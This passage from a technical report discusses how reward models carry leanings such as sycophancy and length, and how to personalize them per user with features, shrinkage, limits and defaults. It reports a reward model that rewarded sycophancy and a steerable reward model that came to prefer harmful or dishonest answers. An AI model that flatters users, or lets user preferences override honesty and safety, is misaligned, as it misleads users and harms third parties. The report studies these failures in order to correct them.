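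For Gemma 3 12B, the estimated weight on sycophancy was positive, so telling users what they wanted to hear raised the reward, although the constitution discourages it. This would have been hard to see in an ordinary reward model, but here the researchers could replace the weight with a penalty. They then asked the trained models to rate the same text for a user who liked it and a user who disliked it. The gap between the ratings shrank substantially for all three language models, including on a type of text that was not in the training data.

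The method controls only the behaviors on its list, so other behaviors can still shift when the weights change. Gaebler and colleagues also trained on the best of a fixed set of answers, which puts less pressure on the reward than reinforcement learning does. Their experiments adjust the reward for everyone, so they don't show whether a model with the penalty still follows an individual user's requests.

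### Per-user weights on shared features

Subtraction cannot help a reward model that barely reacts to what users want. For that, a developer needs training data that record who made each choice. The leading design splits the reward model into features that all users share and a short list of weights for each user. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, write the reward for user $h$ as

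$$r_h(x,y) = w_{h1}\,\phi_1(x,y) + w_{h2}\,\phi_2(x,y) + \dots + w_{hd}\,\phi_d(x,y)$$

Each feature $\phi$ is a number that the network calculates from the prompt and the answer, and each weight is how much this user cares about that feature. The developer first fits the features together with the weights of many raters, using only the raters' choices between answers, so nobody has to name the features. For a new user, the developer keeps the features fixed and fits only that user's weights by ordinary logistic regression, which needs little data.

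Barreto and colleagues tested the design on 500 simulated users, each of whom liked or disliked 13 properties of answers, such as length or the number of adverbs. The model learned its own features without seeing these properties. With 10 comparisons from a new user, it predicted that user's choices about 70 percent of the time, and about 30 comparisons were enough to adapt it well.

A leaning can survive this process if it is built into a feature. Suppose the only feature is $\phi_1 = q + 0.8f$, where $q$ is quality and $f$ is length, coded as in the worked example. A user's weight multiplies both parts, so doubling it doubles the push towards length. A negative weight would favor short answers but also bad ones, so no weight fits a user who wants answers that are both good and short.

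Adding a second feature, $\phi_2 = f$, makes the problem solvable. Weights of 1 and −1.8 give $q - 1.0f$, which matches the users in the example who want short answers. The leaning is still in $\phi_1$, but the second weight cancels it. The leaning remains the default for each user until their feedback is enough to offset it. If the user has answered only a few questions and the fitted second weight has reached just −0.5, the reward is $q + 0.3f$, and the longer of two equally good answers still scores higher.

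One experiment suggests that ordinary reward models are closer to the first case. Barreto and colleagues fitted per-user weights to the features of a reward model trained without distinguishing between raters. With 10 comparisons per user, the adapted model did no better than the unadapted one. They conclude that such features don't capture how users differ. A developer who wants to personalize an existing reward model may therefore have to retrain its features too.

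Their theory also implies that, with a fixed budget, it is better to collect a few comparisons from each of many raters than many from each of a few. If the number of raters is fixed, some error remains however many comparisons each one makes, because the features can reflect only those people's tastes.

Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, tested nearly the same design on real people. Each of 28 volunteers made 15 choices, and the system then wrote personalized versions of GPT-4o's answers. The volunteers preferred these to the originals 67 percent of the time (95 percent interval 57 to 77 percent). The features came from simulated users, so better data might improve this result. However, the volunteers never saw answers from a GPT-4o that had simply been told their preferences.

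A separate test made roughly that comparison, with a language model judging answers in place of the users in the PRISM dataset. Answers written with the participants' own instructions won 61.9 percent of comparisons with generic ones, while answers based on the learned weights won 76.7 percent after only five choices. The judging model's own leanings could affect both figures.

### Borrowing from other users when data are scarce

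Five choices say something about a user, but a lot of it is noise. The usual remedy is *shrinkage*, which mixes the user's own estimate with the average over all users. The weight on the user's own estimate is

$$\text{weight} = \frac{\text{between-user variance}}{\text{between-user variance} + \dfrac{\text{noise variance}}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of comparisons. If users differ a lot, the average is a poor guide and the weight is high. If single choices are very noisy, the weight is low until they add up. With a between-user variance of 0.36 and a noise variance of 1.8, five comparisons give 0.36/(0.36 + 0.36), or 0.5. Twenty give 0.36/(0.36 + 0.09), or 0.8.

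Suppose a user's choices suggest a length preference of −1.5, and the average user's is 0.1. After five comparisons the mixed estimate is 0.5 × (−1.5) + 0.5 × 0.1, or −0.7. After twenty it is −1.18.

The average that the estimate shrinks towards can change which answers a user gets. After two comparisons, the weight is 0.29 and the mixed estimate is −0.36. If the developer had used the reward model's 0.8 as the average instead of the users' 0.1, the estimate would be +0.14, and this user would still get long answers. This mistake would harm new users most, and they have given the least data with which to detect it.

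Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, applied shrinkage to 1,394 PRISM participants who had scored answers from 0 to 100. People use such a scale differently, so Raj fitted a line for each participant that converts the reward model's score into that person's rating. The slope says how far the ratings move for each point of reward, and the offset says how high the person rates in general. Raj then shrank each slope and offset towards the average. These were the errors on ratings held out from the fit:

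| Conversion from reward to rating | Typical error (points out of 100) | Change |
|---|---|---|
| One line for everyone | 25.52 | |
| A separate line for each person | 23.73 | −7.02% |
| Separate lines with shrinkage | 23.33 | −8.58% |

Most of the gain comes from fitting each person separately, and shrinkage adds about 1.6 percentage points. Part of the gain appears even when Raj shuffles the reward scores, because knowing that someone rates everything high helps predict their next rating. Demographic data can't replace the individual fit. Of six attributes, only gender had a detectable relationship with the fitted lines, and it explained less than 2 percent of the variation in the offsets.

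The method corrects only severity and use of the scale, so it doesn't change the kind of leaning discussed here. Raj proves that a line with a positive slope never changes which of two answers scores higher, and accuracy on pairs was 68.34 percent with and without shrinkage. On another dataset, the gain became a loss when predicting coherence ratings for two of three reward models built on Llama-type models. To personalize length, a developer would have to apply the same formula to each user's gap between long and short answers. This seems a natural extension, but Raj doesn't test it.

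An average over all users is also a poor starting point if users fall into opposite camps. In the worked example, the groups are at +1.2 and −1.0, and hardly anyone is near the average of 0.1. The shrinkage formula partly allows for this, since the between-user variance is then 1.21 and five comparisons get a weight of 0.77. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) instead borrows only from similar users. It groups users by their inferred preferences and adds the average score based on similar users' preferences to the average based on the user's own. This and repeated scoring for the same user improved results by about 3 percent. The two averages count equally however much is known about the user, so weighting them with the shrinkage formula might improve the method.

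### Whether better reward accuracy gives better answers

All these methods aim to predict users' choices more accurately. In *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested whether more accurate prediction leads to better answers for users. They used reward-guided decoding, in which the reward model helps the language model choose each token. This avoids training a separate language model for every user, which they consider infeasible at scale.

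On a set of preferences about summaries, they measured how often the combined system scored the preferred summary higher. The rank correlation between this and the reward model's own accuracy was between 0.08 and 0.31, depending on the language model. They then had the system write titles for researchers' abstracts, and measured the overlap of words with the titles that the researchers had actually used. With a 7-billion-parameter language model, these were some of the results:

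| Method | Reward accuracy | Word overlap with the real title |
|---|---|---|
| No personalization | | 45.5 |
| Personalized reward model (LoRE) | 66% | 46.0 |
| Ordinary reward model | 85% | 46.0 |
| Retrieved examples of the user's titles in the prompt | | 48.9 |

The two reward models differed in accuracy by almost 20 points, but this made no difference to the titles. Showing the language model the user's earlier titles worked better than using either reward model. By its own scores, the ordinary reward model had improved 99.9 percent of the titles.

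A weakness in the test probably explains part of this. The rejected title in each pair came from another researcher's paper on a similar topic. A reward model can reject it simply because it doesn't fit the abstract, and the ordinary reward model reached 85 percent accuracy with no information about the user. Accuracy on this test is therefore a weak measure of personalization. Titles are also very short, and retrieved examples obviously help when the task is to imitate someone's writing.

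The result is also specific to guiding single tokens. When Barreto and colleagues used their adapted reward model to choose among up to 40 finished answers, simulated users preferred its choices to the ordinary reward model's, and the advantage grew with the number of answers. Reward models learn from complete answers, so better accuracy is most likely to help when they choose among complete answers. Even then, Ma and colleagues found only weak correlations between benchmark accuracy and the quality of the selected answers. A developer who has corrected a leaning should therefore compare answers from before and after the correction, using a judge other than the reward model.

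### Preferences applied where they do not belong

Higher responsiveness can also do harm. Someone who enjoys jokes and emojis in everyday chat doesn't want them in a letter to a court. In *BenchPreS*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave ten language models the stored profiles of ten invented users, each with five style preferences, and asked for formal messages to recipients such as a tax agent or a loan officer. Human annotators had decided which preferences suited each message.

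| Language model | Suitable preferences applied | Unsuitable preferences applied | The same, when told to be selective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89% | 86% | 13% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 88% | 61% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88% | 53% | 14% |
| GPT-5.2 | 87% | 41% | 22% |

Yoon and colleagues conclude that models which follow preferences more also misapply them more. This is roughly true across all ten models, mostly because two weaker models rarely applied preferences at all. The four models in the table applied suitable preferences almost equally often but differed by a factor of two in how often they applied unsuitable ones, so applying suitable preferences and ignoring unsuitable ones are at least partly separate skills. Instructing models to be selective greatly reduced misapplication and lowered wanted personalization by less than four points. The study tested models that write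 answers, not reward models, and newer models may do better.

Jang, Jun and Lee (2026), in *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure*, looked for the cause in smaller open models. When asked only whether a stored preference suited the message, Gemma 4 31B correctly excluded 99 percent of unsuitable preferences. But it used them when it wrote the message, and a judge rated their presence at 9.4 on a scale from 1 to 10.

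To find out why, the researchers measured the log-odds that a model would label a preference "apply" rather than "suppress". Telling the model that it would have to write an answer afterwards raised these log-odds, by 3.0 for the smallest model on the *BenchPreS* data. Its ability to tell suitable preferences from unsuitable ones barely changed. In this report's terms, the models had a leaning towards applying preferences, but their understanding was intact.

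Subtracting a constant should work in that situation, and it mostly did. Jang and colleagues estimated the shift on a fifth of the data and subtracted it before each decision. This raised the share of unsuitable preferences that the smallest model excluded from 15 to 71 percent. On another dataset, the effect on the written answers was smaller. The judge's rating of unsuitable content fell from 5.4 to 4.9, and the subtraction changed nothing for Gemma. Making the decision in a separate call, before any writing, also worked. On the *BenchPreS* data, it cut the rating for Gemma's answers from 9.4 to 1.1.

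### Keeping a leaning as the default

When a user hasn't expressed a preference, the reward model needs a default. Keeping its existing leaning is reasonable if such users share it, as they might with reward model C in the earlier example.

The evidence has to come from the choices of users who state no preference, because they may differ from users who do. No published test seems to compare a reward model's defaults with such choices. Without one, the average over all users is a safer starting point than the model's own leaning, for the same reason as in shrinkage.

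A default is harder to defend when it concerns values. Probably no developer chose the leaning toward "freedom" or "love" that a reward model inherits from its base model. When users are evenly split on a question, even a default that matches the average will be wrong for about half of them.

### Keeping a leaning as a limit

A reward model should keep some of its leanings even when a user objects to them. The steerable reward model by Hong and colleagues came to prefer harmful or dishonest answers when its examples favored them. The ordinary reward models in the same study couldn't follow such examples because their standards were fixed in training. That rigidity frustrates a user who wants shorter answers, but here it protected against harmful or dishonest ones.

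They also mixed examples where the better answer helps with a harmless request and examples where it refuses a harmful one. As the share of harmless requests rose, the model became more accurate on requests it should answer and less accurate on those it should refuse. This trade-off was milder with one base model than with the other. Gaebler and colleagues saw the same pattern in trained language models, where a higher weight on helpfulness made answers both more helpful and more harmful.

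Hong and colleagues restrain their model during training with a penalty that pulls its predictions towards a neutral point, where either answer is equally likely to be preferred. With $N$ examples and their chosen setting, the ideal prediction for the preferred answer is $(1 + 10N)/(2 + 10N)$, which is 92 percent with one example and 99 percent with eight. The penalty offers no protection against harm, because it makes the model's prediction of a harmful preference less confident but doesn't pull it towards the safe answer.

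A developer could add a safety feature whose weight no user can change, and Barreto and colleagues note that their design makes such features easy to add. But a user's other weights can still outweigh the safety penalty. If a harmful answer loses 3 points on safety and gains 4 from those other weights, it wins by 1 point. Removing unsafe answers before the reward model ranks the rest avoids this, though it relies on a detector that will sometimes reject harmless answers.

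The same reasoning applies to agreement with false claims. If a user asks for gentler corrections, a personalized reward model should reflect that preference, but the user's weights shouldn't determine whether a false claim is corrected at all.

### Combining reward models, or asking the user

If one reward model has an unwanted leaning, a developer can switch to another or use several. Averaging several models doesn't remove a leaning they share. A group of models is more useful when each represents different people. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) proves that even a small group without outliers can accurately represent a varied population's preferences, and gives a practical way to train one. But the group describes the population as a whole, so a personalized system still needs a way to choose which model should serve each user.

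The most direct way to learn a user's preference is to ask. This works best when the user's stated criteria don't settle which response is better and the answer will be useful again. Answering takes the user time, so the questions should be informative. The system by Shenfeld and colleagues shows the user the pair of responses whose ranking is least certain under its current estimate of the user's weights. Fifteen questions chosen this way did as well as more than 40 chosen at random.

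Comparisons also help people who can't put their preferences into words, but users can't see what the system has inferred from them. Shenfeld and colleagues had GPT-4 label the learned features, and several labels, such as "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness", would make sense to users. A developer could show someone the default ("answers are usually detailed") next to a control for changing it. Shenfeld and colleagues didn't test this, and people may not use such controls. When a user overrides the default, asking again would be annoying because they have already said what they want.

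### Who decides which leanings are errors

Barreto and colleagues give the clearest argument for leaving this to users. Suppose 51 percent of people prefer one answer to a subjective question and 49 percent prefer the other. A system that treats everyone alike can always give the first answer, which leaves 49 percent dissatisfied every time, or alternate, which leaves everyone dissatisfied about half the time. A system that knows each user's preference can satisfy nearly everyone. On this view, any leaning that a user's own choices don't support is an error for that user, whatever the developer thinks of it.

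However, people sometimes prefer things that few would defend on reflection. If users favor flattering answers by 0.5 logits and the reward model does too, the anchored leaning is zero, and the method in the worked example would not detect a problem. Gaebler and colleagues treat sycophancy and gender stereotypes in preference data as label bias, meaning a gap between what annotators chose and what the developer wants a model to learn. In one experiment, they altered preference data to favor jobs that fit gender stereotypes. Language models trained with ordinary reward models learned the bias and also showed it in movie recommendations. Models trained with the list of criteria learned very little of it, because the list could not represent which gender a recommendation favored.

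But a developer's norms have no special authority either. Anthropic wrote the constitution in that study, and Gemma's rankings rewarded sycophancy even with it as a guide. Gaebler and colleagues accept that neither constitutions nor preference data settle whose values a model should reflect, but their method offers a visible weight that people can argue about.

The dispute is easier to resolve for some leanings than for others. An answer that is too long hurts almost no one but the user, so the user's choice should be the standard. A false medical claim is wrong even if the user likes it, and help with a crime harms people who had no say, so the developer has the better case on both. Political content is the hardest case because often no fact settles the matter, yet a system that gives each person their own politics may affect more than that person. By changing two weights, Gaebler and colleagues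 moved their models across a range of political positions about as wide as that of existing models. A developer who leaves such weights alone still has a model with a political position, and should at least tell users what it is.

### Matching the case to the option

In the table below, responsiveness is "low" if it is well below that of users' own choices. "Inference" marks advice that no study has tested in this form.

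| What the measurement shows | Responsiveness | Truth or safety at stake | What to do | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Override | Adequate | No | Subtract the anchored leaning, then check other features of the trained model's answers | Tested for all users together, not for individuals |
| Override | Low | No | Subtract it, and train per-user weights that shrink towards the users' average | Inference; studies have tested the parts separately |
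| Override | Adequate | Yes | Keep the leaning as a limit and tell the user about it | Inference |
| Override | Low | Yes | Keep the limit, and raise responsiveness only for other features | Inference |
| Gap-filling | Adequate | No | Use silent users' choices as the default, and ask if users are divided | Inference |
| Gap-filling | Low | No | Set the same default, and raise responsiveness so that users can change it | Inference |
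| Gap-filling | Adequate | Yes | Keep the leaning as the default, and test with reversed examples whether users can switch it off | Inference |
| Gap-filling | Low | Yes | Keep the leaning, and add a separate limit before raising responsiveness | Inference |
| No leaning | Low | No | State the preference as explicit criteria, show examples of what the user likes, or train per-user weights | Tested, mostly with simulated users or narrow tasks |
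| No leaning | Low | Yes | Add a limit first, then do the same | Inference |
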